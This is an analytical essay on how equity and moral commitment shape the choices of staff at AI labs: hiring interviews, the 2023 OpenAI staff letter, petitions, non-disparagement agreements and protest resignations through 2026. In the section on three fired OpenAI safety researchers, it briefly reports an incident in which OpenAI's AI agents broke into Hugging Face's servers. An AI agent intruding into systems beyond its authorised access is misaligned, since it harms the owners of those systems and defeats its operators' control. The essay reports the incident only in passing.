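Anthropic tries to screen for motive. Every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated by colleagues, a practice that the company's president, Daniela Amodei, has said dates from its first day. Candidates describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. Interviewers also ask some candidates how they would feel if a safety decision sent the stock to zero. Two former employees told Axios that this question was added later, and posts on the anonymous workplace site Blind suggest that interviewers were using it in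 2025. The questions are suggested rather than scripted, which may be why other candidates remember a milder version about safety decisions that could reduce revenue.

Even at more than $4,000, coaching costs little compared with the pay on offer. The damage it does depends on who passes with and without it. Suppose that 1,000 applicants have the technical skills, and that 300 of them are guided by moral commitment and the other 700 by money.

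| Who passes the interview | Committed people who pass | Others who pass | Committed share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the committed, 50% of the others | 270 | 350 | 44% |
| 90% of both groups, after the others prepare | 270 | 630 | 30% |
| 80% of the committed, 90% of the others | 240 | 630 | 28% |

The interview helps identify committed candidates when applicants are unprepared. Once uncommitted applicants learn the right answer, it no longer helps, because 30% of those who pass are committed, the same share as among all applicants. In the last row the share falls slightly below 30%, because some committed candidates answer too frankly and are rejected. This could happen in practice. The candidate who admitted to caring about the stock also wanted to do the most good and remain ethical, and wrote on Blind that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer.

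Applicants may no longer need coaching, since they can read about the question in published articles. An answer to the request for a moral quandary is probably harder to fake, because an interviewer can ask what the candidate gave up and who else was involved. A candidate's record is even better evidence, particularly if they worked on AI safety when it paid badly.

Even if applicants don't answer honestly, the stock question could still affect who joins by putting some people off. An applicant who hopes to retire on the shares may prefer a lab that doesn't raise the possibility of making them worthless. Staff who were warned before joining that a safety decision might wipe out their equity may also be less likely to fight such a decision, even if they came for the money.

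## When staff act together: the 2023 OpenAI letter and later petitions

In November 2023, nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave together for another employer after the board dismissed their chief executive. Within two days of the threat, most of the directors who had dismissed him had agreed to go. Critics cite the episode as proof that the staff put their shares ahead of the company's mission, though the staff accused the directors of not caring about the mission.

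### Five days in November

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive and announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". The directors had told him of his removal minutes before the announcement. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him.

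Staff had been about to sell some of their shares in a tender offer that the investment firm Thrive Capital was arranging. Clark had reported in *Thrive Capital to Lead Purchase of OpenAI Employee Shares* that the offer would value the company at $80 billion or more. By mid-November the valuation was about $86 billion, and investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more, according to The Information. Shared equally among OpenAI's 770 employees, $1 billion would come to about $1.3 million each, though former staff and other investors could sell too. An earlier sale had valued the company at $29 billion, so its valuation had nearly tripled.

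On Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell shares told The Information that they now expected the sale to fail or go ahead at a lower price. That night most of the staff, including Murati, publicly backed Altman and Brockman, many by posting heart emojis. By the end of the evening the sale looked safe again because staff were working to bring the two men back.

Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Dozens of employees announced they were quitting. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, then hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group.

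The staff released their letter on Monday. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the final paragraph, in which they wrote that they "may choose to resign" and follow Altman to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. They would do so "imminently" unless every director resigned, two new independent directors joined the board, and Altman and Brockman got their jobs back. About two thirds of the staff had signed when InformationWeek published *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 had signed, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had helped remove Altman three days earlier.

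Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Only one of the four directors who had removed him kept a seat. The share sale resumed and closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion.

### Why so many people signed

Staff stood to lose money both if Altman stayed away and if they carried out their threat to join Microsoft. Fortune (2023) judged the share sale "as good as dead" without him, whether the staff stayed put or followed him to Microsoft. Some investors were considering valuing their OpenAI stakes at zero. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarises interviews in which current and former employees called the threat a bluff. Salaries started at about $300,000, and a typical equity package was worth $2 million over four years. Microsoft had promised to match their pay, but only verbally, and one employee doubted it would replace their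 lost equity. Another admitted Altman was not the best chief executive, but said millions of dollars were at stake.

At a valuation of $86 billion, the $1 billion share sale covered about 1.2% of the company, so most of what employees owned would have stayed unsold. They had more reason to worry about what all their equity would be worth in a few years than about the payout in December.

Equity explains why the staff as a group wanted Altman back much better than it explains why each of them signed. Suppose $2 million of an engineer's wealth depended on his return, and 700 colleagues had already signed. If her signature raised the chance of his return by 1 in 10,000, it was worth $200 to her. Concern for humanity would also have given her less reason to sign, because her signature was so unlikely to change the outcome. People in her position usually leave campaigning to others, but signing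 this letter took only a minute, and its wording committed her to nothing.

Refusing to sign could have cost her far more than $200. Sohail relays that some employees told Business Insider they had felt pressure to sign. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI #8* that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who did not sign, has described the same pressure. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed Altman, said in a 2024 interview that many staff were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against others. Toner has an interest in this explanation, since it makes the revolt look less like a verdict on the board's decision, but it fits the way the signatures accumulated. An employee who hasn't signed a letter doesn't stand out when only 50 people have. By Monday night only 23 names were missing, so a returning chief executive could easily have identified who had not signed.

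Pressure of this kind can't explain how the revolt began. The employees who posted hearts on Saturday, and the dozens who quit on Sunday, acted before staying silent would have stood out. Some of them were surely loyal to Altman. Carter (2023), in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk*, reports that some signatories held work visas they could lose if they had to quit, and treats this as a sign of their loyalty to him. The risk was smaller than it sounds, though, because new sponsors would have been easy to find. Microsoft had offered everyone a job, and Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, describes the head of Salesforce, a software company, trying to hire the same people.

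Distrust of the board probably mattered at least as much as affection for Altman. The directors had explained almost nothing, even inside the company, as SemiAnalysis complained at the time. Six months later, in her 2024 interview, Toner gave their main reasons. She said that Altman had withheld information from the directors and misinformed them about the company's safety processes, and that two executives had given them evidence of his lying. When Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, Toner testified that the cause was "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single event, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". According to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya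 Nadella, testified that he "never got clarity" about the board's reasons. Toner also said that Murati's conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their decision, and that Murati had seemed uninterested in telling her team so.

Staff deciding on Monday whether to sign therefore knew very little about the case against Altman. They knew that the board had dismissed him without giving details, had replaced two chief executives in three days, and had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Staff quoted that remark in their letter as evidence that the board was unfit. The remark is easier to defend than they acknowledged, because OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to start helping it. One might expect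 people who put the mission above the company to hesitate over the remark, but very few did.

But a committed employee also had to consider what would happen if the board won. Altman would be at Microsoft with many of OpenAI's best researchers, doing the same work for a company that no nonprofit controlled. From Monday morning, holding out could no longer slow that work much, so someone who cared only about safety could reasonably prefer a weakened OpenAI board to none. But the signatories undermined this defence by threatening to move the work to Microsoft themselves, using the outcome that was worst for the mission as leverage to get what they wanted.

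Sutskever gave a version of the mission defence under oath, testifying that he signed because he feared OpenAI would otherwise collapse, according to CTech. His vested OpenAI shares were worth $4 billion at the time, according to evidence from the lawsuit. His signature reveals little about his motives, because saving the company also saved his fortune. His earlier vote to remove Altman is much better evidence, since someone motivated mainly by money would be unlikely to dismiss a successful chief executive weeks before a share sale, though he may not have foreseen the effect on the share price. He was also a founder and director, so even if his motives were clear, they would be little guide to the engineers' motives.

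### What the count can show

The number of signatures limits how much the letter can reveal about motives, whatever probabilities one assumes. Suppose that money governed half of the 770 staff and moral commitment governed the other half. In the case most favourable to the money view, all 23 people who didn't sign were in the committed half, and about 94% of that half signed.

| Staff governed by money | Committed staff who must have signed | Signatories governed by money |
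|---|---|---|
| 385 of 770 (50%) | 362 of 385 (94%) | 385 of 747 (51.5%) |
| 693 of 770 (90%) | 54 of 77 (70%) | 693 of 747 (92.8%) |

Because almost everyone signed the 2023 OpenAI letter, learning that a particular person signed can raise an observer's estimate that money motivated them from 50% to at most 51.5%, or from 90% to at most 92.8%. Almost everyone in any large group of staff must also have signed.

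By the same arithmetic, if 200 of the staff had joined too recently to sell shares in the December tender offer, at least 177 of them signed anyway. The chance to sell that month can't have motivated them, although they may have hoped their shares would be valuable later. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* concludes that the vast majority of employees preferred a traditional start-up, partly because it would make their equity worth millions. That may well be true, but the 747 signatures don't show it, because staff who were furious with the board and gave no thought to their shares would have signed too.

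The 23 who did not sign might be more informative, if anyone knew their reasons. Mowshowitz suggests that a large share of them had left OpenAI within six months, which could mean that colleagues froze them out or that they already disliked the company's direction. Aschenbrenner's refusal was not a vote for the old board. He agreed that the directors should resign, and objected that the letter did not call for an independent new board. (The staff did ask for two "lead independent directors", but they also suggested who the directors might be.)

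The board gave way within about a day and a half, so hardly anyone had to act on their threat to leave. If the directors had held out for another month, employees would have had to choose between working for Shear, following Altman and joining another lab, with very different consequences for each choice. Outsiders would have learned much more from those decisions.

### Petitions against an employer's interests

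Signatures are better evidence of moral commitment when the signatories ask their employer to give something up. Staff did this in three petitions, although each put their careers at risk more than their equity.

| Petition | Signatories | Share of staff | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff against Project Maven, 2018 | about 4,000 | under 5% | Google let the contract lapse |
| Google and OpenAI staff supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, February 2026 | about 300 | under 7%, even if all of them had worked at OpenAI | The Pentagon still ended Anthropic's contract |
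| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | more than 1,100 | about 11% at most of OpenAI and Anthropic together | The labs signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House two months later |

Project Maven was a contract under which Google helped the US Defense Department use AI to analyse drone footage. Employees who objected wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel it and to promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". They signed their own names within the company, so they risked their promotions and their relations with managers. About a dozen also resigned. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, a commitment it dropped in 2025.

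The protest shows that a small minority of staff can change a very large company's decision. It is weaker evidence about how equity influences staff, because losing the contract would not have noticeably changed the value of anyone's shares. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, when Google's parent company had yearly revenue of more than $100 billion. Staff who cared only about the share price had no reason to sign the petition and no strong reason to oppose it.

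The dispute behind the February 2026 petition began when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military uses of its models. Employees of its competitors signed the petition, which asked their own employers to hold to the same limits. Doing so could have cost those employers government business, while OpenAI shareholders had reason to welcome Anthropic's loss of a customer. Unlike the 2023 letter, then, the petition went against the financial interest of at least the OpenAI staff who signed it. However, signatories could keep their names off the public list, and signing anonymously is a small sacrifice. The petition didn't stop OpenAI from announcing its own agreement with the Pentagon within days. Altman said that the agreement included limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

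In "Pacing the Frontier", staff at several labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The choice to slow every lab at once separates financial from moral motives, because it could lower the value of staff's shares without any lab losing its lead.

The financial sacrifice involved in signing was tiny, however. Suppose that an engineer has $10 million of shares, that a pacing agreement would cut her lab's value by 10%, and that the petition raises the chance of one by a percentage point. The whole petition then costs her

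> $10 million × 10% × 1% = $10,000

in expectation, and her own contribution as one of 1,100 signatories accounts for about $9 of it. So the petition is poor evidence that its signatories would give up wealth for safety. It is better evidence about their beliefs. At least 1,100 people with a stake in faster progress said that progress might need slowing, which counts against the idea that equity reliably persuades its owners that all is well. It doesn't rule out a weaker effect, since perhaps nine in ten of their colleagues did not sign. Many of those colleagues may never have read the petition, or may have thought it badly designed.

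Whether people sign a letter under their own names often reveals more than how many sign. In June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter asking AI companies to be more transparent and not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns. Most had worked at OpenAI, as Business Insider noted, and the four who still worked there all withheld their names. Seven months earlier, nearly all of OpenAI's employees had signed a much angrier letter to the board, which was formally in charge of the company. They evidently didn't expect the board to stay in charge, while anyone who criticized Altman in 2024 had every reason to think he would.

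### Did researchers change OpenAI's policy in 2026?

By autumn 2026, some researchers were trying to influence their employers without petitions. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes a small group of highly paid scientists who criticised company strategy in public and sometimes seemed to get their way. Researchers and other employees told her they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly attacked. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempts to make a deal with the Pentagon.

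An OpenAI spokesperson gave Curi a different account, saying that the company has plenty of internal debate but that what "ultimately drives our policy positions" is what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing. People close to the companies gave her another explanation, that AI had become unpopular, safety incidents had drawn attention, and executives who now thought some regulation was inevitable wanted to shape it.

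Each group has a reason to favour its own account. Researchers want to believe that their objections work, and a company negotiating with governments doesn't want to seem to take orders from its staff. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, but a frustrated negotiator might say that whether or not it was true. A White House official, by contrast, called the company an incredible partner.

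The timing of the California decision fits the political explanation best. A company that supports a bill at the last minute may have concluded that the bill would pass anyway, in which case it gave up little by supporting it. Staff pressure could have produced the same timing if the argument inside OpenAI lasted that long. The evidence from the Illinois bill is similarly ambiguous.

Brockman's cancelled donation is the most specific evidence, and it concerns one founder-level executive, not OpenAI's policy. The researchers' criticism came before the cancellation, so they may well have influenced him. But news of the cancellation came about five weeks before the midterm elections, when a large gift from an AI executive could have embarrassed the candidates it was meant to help. Cancelling also let him keep $25 million, so it required no financial sacrifice.

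An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep the best researchers. If that is right, OpenAI's leaders could have changed course for purely commercial reasons, in response to their researchers' moral commitments. The model of motivated workers predicts something similar, since an employer gains by moving its mission towards that of staff it can't easily replace. This fits poorly with the superstakeholder argument, which predicts that powerful employees with equity will push a lab towards profit. Employees' leverage, which helped to restore Altman in 2023, seems to have worked in favour of regulation three years later.

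One could test how much the researchers achieved by looking at issues that they care about and politicians mostly ignore, such as how much computing power a lab reserves for safety research. If OpenAI also makes concessions on those issues, staff pressure is the likely cause. Politics explains more if the company changes only the policies that lawmakers are already acting on.

### Are wealthy researchers freer to speak?

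Curi reports that competition for talent drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers paid this much are hard to replace, which protects them when they speak out, however much they own. Their wealth may also make speaking out easier, but large packages give them more to lose.

A rough calculation separates these effects. Suppose that a named criticism of the lab brings a probability *p* of dismissal, and that the critic has *V* in vested shares and *U* in unvested ones. If satisfaction again rises with the logarithm of wealth, the expected cost of speaking is

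> p × ln((V + U) ÷ V)

Daniel, the engineer from the earlier example, has $3 million vested and $2 million unvested. The other rows are invented colleagues of his.

| Researcher | Vested | Unvested | Chance of dismissal | Expected loss of shares | Loss of satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | $3 million | $2 million | 5% | $100,000 | 0.026 |
| Twenty times as rich | $60 million | $40 million | 5% | $2,000,000 | 0.026 |
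| Equally rich, but hard to replace | $60 million | $40 million | 1% | $400,000 | 0.005 |
| Rich and almost fully vested | $98 million | $2 million | 5% | $100,000 | 0.001 |

The second researcher is twenty times as rich as Daniel but no freer, because she also has twenty times as much to lose. Being hard to replace cuts the cost to a fifth, and having almost everything vested cuts it to about a twenty-fifth. This may be why vesting terms matter as much as the size of the package. Curi lists favourable vesting schedules and loose rules about online posting among the perks of elite researchers.

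Those loose rules make it harder to credit wealth with making researchers outspoken, since people say more when their employer lets them. The same researchers also use their freedom to celebrate their own results and disparage rivals, so speaking freely is not in itself a sign of conscience. The protection also has limits, as in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three employees it accused of mishandling sensitive information.

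Some staff have spoken out before they were free to sell most of their shares. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and attacked its safety practices, several colleagues still at the company publicly endorsed his criticism. The company's listing was two months away. They may already have sold some stock in the spring, and they may have guessed that dismissing them just before a listing would look terrible, but they still had a great deal to lose on paper if the listing went badly.

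The cleanest comparison would be between staff who are wealthy but easy to replace and staff who are hard to replace but have no vested shares. An office manager who joined a lab in its first year may be in the first group, with tens of millions of dollars in vested shares, and a celebrated researcher hired last month may be in the second. If early office staff criticise their employers as openly as newly hired stars do, wealth frees people to speak. If only the stars do, labs tolerate their criticism because they need their work, and that tolerance could disappear once AI systems can do more of the research.

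## Resignations, forfeited equity and silence

An engineer who signs a petition shares the financial cost with the other shareholders, but if she resigns, she bears it alone. In the earlier example, Daniel's anonymous criticism of his lab cost him an expected $500, while quitting cost him $2 million. If financial incentives determine what AI lab staff do, they should most strongly affect who leaves and who speaks out.

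### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose even their vested equity unless they signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a report by Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who saw the terms, that the promise lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement would break it. In two cases Piper reviewed, OpenAI gave the departing employee seven days to sign.

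People resign for many reasons, but staff who received these agreements were already leaving, so the money at stake depended only on whether they agreed to stay silent. Only refusing to sign could lose them money, possibly a great deal, so anyone who cared only about money would have signed.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused. He had joined OpenAI's governance team in 2022 and quit in April 2024, after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence. He estimated that the equity at risk made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If it was worth about $2 million, as press accounts suggest, the family would have had about $350,000 left. On the earlier assumption that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, the loss would have been

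> ln(2.35 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 1.9

which is about ten times the loss to the colleague who had $10 million and gave up another $2 million.

Kokotajlo said he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He may have doubted that OpenAI would carry out its threat, but even if he put the chance at only one in four, his expected loss was still more than twice his richer colleague's certain loss. He eventually kept the equity, but he couldn't have known that he would when he refused, so his refusal is just as informative about his motives.

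Jacob Hilton, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2023, did sign the agreement. After OpenAI released him from it, he wrote publicly that he had signed only to keep his vested equity. Within weeks he also signed the June 2024 letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns. He had stayed quiet for the money, not because he had no complaints, and he cared enough about the subject to speak once doing so no longer put his shares at risk.

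The policy ended within days of Vox's first report. Altman apologised on May 18, 2024, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that, according to documents leaked soon afterwards, he and other senior executives had signed papers with such terms, though his signature doesn't prove that he had read them. Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly* describes a message from Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, saying that the clause dated from 2019. OpenAI then told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity or enforce the non-disparagement terms, and it removed those terms from its standard exit paperwork.

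Kokotajlo's refusal to sign shows that moral commitment can outweigh a very large sum. We can't tell how often it does, because we don't know how many people signed between 2019 and 2024.

### What restrains and protects leavers now

Staff who leave an AI lab still owe it confidentiality. Kokotajlo, for example, remained bound by the agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI. Former staff can say that they distrust a lab's leaders, but they often can't publish the details outsiders would need to judge whether they are right.

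An Anthropic co-founder said in July 2024 that the company's severance agreements had also included non-disparagement terms by default. He added that the company had never tied them to vested equity, was removing them, and would not enforce them against people with safety concerns. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind held some staff in Britain to noncompete agreements of up to a year, while continuing to pay them.

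Vested shares can discourage criticism even when no contract forbids it. Fortune (2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher, Ho, who had just started a company and was worried about his OpenAI equity, which he couldn't yet sell and called a "huge proportion of my net worth". A private company can choose whether to include former staff in its tender offers, as OpenAI did in 2026, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Once Anthropic's lock-up ends, its former staff will be able to sell their vested shares on the stock market without the company's goodwill.

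A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars companies that train the most powerful models from retaliating against current employees who report a serious danger to the public. But it covers only staff whose job includes managing such risks, and only reports to managers, colleagues with authority over the problem, or state and federal authorities. It probably wouldn't protect a model-training researcher who posts a warning on social media.

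### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon gave up all his Anthropic equity to leave the company. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI until May 2026 and then at Anthropic for four months. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his resignation post, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives".

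Anthropic's shares start to vest after six months, and Coxon left two months short of that, as he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. (The typical Anthropic employee, with an estimated nine months at the company, has therefore passed this date, and would not lose an entire first grant by leaving.)

The timing of Coxon's resignation is better evidence of his motives than the resignation itself. Suppose his grant was worth $4 million and vested over four years, with the first six months' worth vesting all at once in November. He would have received $500,000 by working two more months. Someone leaving because of exhaustion or a better offer would usually wait. His haste is easier to explain if he thought that staying was wrong or that his warning was urgent.

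He still had equity in OpenAI, which made the sacrifice easier, but his warning didn't protect that equity. He criticised OpenAI as well as Anthropic and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would presumably hurt the value of both companies. He may also have hoped for recognition, though he could hardly have expected more than 100 million views.

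Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would force it to do so later. He still accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, because he thought that taking part in the race was irresponsible however carefully the company tested each model.

According to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the coming year made up his mind. He had assumed that society would be taking superintelligence seriously by the time it was close, but he recalled that some of the people he spoke to no longer expected regulation to arrive in time. His resignation therefore doesn't fit the simple story of a committed employee quitting because a lab broke a promise. An outsider could not have predicted that he would leave in September from his vesting date, which suggested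 he would stay until November, or from his concern about AI risk alone, which he already had in August. His decision depended on what he had just learned, as the third view of lab staff would suggest.

### Other departures in 2026

不懂经 summarises interviews that New York Magazine published on October 5, 2026, with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their reasons for leaving differed, so people who resign for moral reasons don't necessarily share the same morals. Some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and others thought they could study AI's effects on jobs better from outside. Pamela Mishkin, who had led OpenAI's economic research team, was worried about a painful transition for workers, a concern that a survey about extinction would not measure.

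David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained his decision in *The Atlantic* on October 3. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that he had led transparency work on the company's safety team and had been responsible for the safety reports on twelve major model releases. He objected to a culture of constant sprints, in which OpenAI released a model, found its problems and then fixed them. He wanted AI labs to run more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where one person's mistake shouldn't be able to cause a disaster. He wrote that he and his colleagues had been so busy with the next release that they had little time even to consider fundamental changes.

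Robinson's complaint came from years of direct experience, and he described a working routine that other employees could confirm or dispute. But someone tired of the pace might make the same complaint, and exhaustion is hard to separate from moral objection when one schedule causes both.

Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counts at least four senior figures who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a single week in February, and describes ethical concerns as what the departures had in common. That probably oversimplifies their reasons. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, did object to a particular business decision in a *New York Times* essay, which criticised the company's plans for advertising and the risk that ChatGPT would manipulate its users. Advertising should raise OpenAI's revenue, so someone concerned only with the value of their shares would have welcomed it.

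Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril" but gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Two co-founders of xAI left the same week. Founders leave companies for many reasons, and counting those two because of when they left would inflate the number of protest resignations.

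### The three researchers OpenAI fired

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the beginning of October 2026. The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

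The three gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three alleged OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them, and worried that it might retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI said it had not abandoned the commitment.

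Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can share more than the rules allow because he thinks safety requires it, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against staff who annoy its managers. OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, so outsiders can't compare their treatment with that of staff who broke the same rules for other reasons.

The dismissals are also weak evidence of how much the three would have sacrificed for safety. If they thought they were doing their jobs, they may not have known that they were risking their unvested equity. They published their letter after losing their jobs, so they weren't risking those by publishing it.

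Their former colleagues have more reason to be careful. Daniel assumed a 5% chance that his lab would dismiss him for criticism under his own name, which made the expected cost about $100,000. If he read about the three researchers and raised his estimate to 10%, the expected cost would double, even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is accurate.

### How many people leave in protest?

Mills contrasts Coxon with earlier protesters, who had resigned after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. Each person's time at the lab gives a rough check on this. The last column of the table assumes a four-year grant that vests evenly after an initial waiting period, and ignores later grants.

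| Who left | Lab and date | Time there | Part of first grant vested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | about 2 years | about half |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | over 3 years | over three quarters |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | about 2 years | about half |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | over 2 years | over half |
| Zarkesh | Anthropic, summer 2026 | nearly 2 years | nearly half |
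| David Robinson | OpenAI, autumn 2026 | 3.5 years | about 88% |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | 4 months | none |

Of the seven, only Coxon left before any of his grant had vested. The other six had probably vested much of their grants and forfeited the rest, unless they had received newer grants. Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, and his colleague Jeff Wu then joined Anthropic. A new employer's equity can replace what a protester forfeits, so the financial sacrifice is the difference between the two.

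Protest resignations are rare. According to a headline in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* (Nikitas, 2026), Coxon and nine other researchers quit with warnings. Five people in the table left OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026, or one in 2,000 of the two companies' roughly 10,000 staff. Even if ten times as many left quietly for similar reasons, that would be only 0.5% of staff. Either few employees put moral commitment first, or most of those who do don't believe their lab has done anything bad enough to quit over.

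The proportion who left was much higher among safety staff. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and that only about 16 were left by August 2024. That is a fall of about 47%, though the 14 who left were under 2% of the 770 staff OpenAI had in late 2023. Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI, and some of the 14 may have left because their managers did. Still, knowing who worked on safety would have helped an outsider predict who would leave that year.

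### Whistleblowers in other industries

Research on corporate fraud offers larger samples. Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, found that companies granted ordinary staff more stock options while misreporting their finances. Among these companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblowing allegations.

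Options can discourage disclosure more than shares do. If a disclosure cuts the share price from $50 to $25, a shareholder loses half the value of her shares, but someone with an option to buy at $25 could lose nearly all of its value. Most of Anthropic's options are less sensitive to such a fall. Their average exercise price is $2.91, so they would lose about 52% of their value if the share price halved from $83.

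The study doesn't prove that stock options kept employees quiet. Fast-growing companies may both grant more options and face more temptation to misreport, and the data may omit frauds that everyone kept quiet about.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 17% of them to light. In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, that person was fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

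Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. A whistleblower who exposes fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered, and such rewards are most available in healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. If the reward explains the whole gap, employees would not have exposed about two thirds of those healthcare cases without it. But healthcare fraud may also be easier to document, and some employees in other industries spoke up with no such reward and a high risk of retaliation.

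A reward of 15% of the money recovered would replace Daniel's $2 million of unvested shares only if the government recovered about $13 million. There is no such reward for warning that a lab is taking a dangerous but lawful risk, which is what most AI protesters allege.

### Should people who are worried leave?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading labs. Some former employees have reached the same conclusion about their own jobs. Kokotajlo told New York Magazine that OpenAI's leaders were good at listening to concerns and agreeing with them, but then did nothing. He described the labs' reasoning as a kind of moral debt, in which they take risks now to gain power that they promise to use well later. A lab can keep putting off that promise as long as a competitor is still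 advancing.

There are serious arguments for staying. Researchers inside a lab can study its most capable models and argue with the people who decide how to use them. Fried and Mills (2026) write in *AI's rebellion phase* that any deal the companies make will have to satisfy their top scientists. When staff committed to safety leave, they also become a smaller share of those who remain. If a lab has 1,000 staff, 100 of them committed to safety, and 60 of those quit, the committed share falls from 10% to about 4%. OpenAI kept releasing models after losing almost half of its safety specialists in 2024, so mass departures don't necessarily slow a lab down.

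Whether resigning makes sense may depend on the job. Coxon's work made models more capable, so by leaving he at least stopped contributing to what he feared. Someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour has a better reason to stay, unless managers ignore the results or use them mainly for reassurance.

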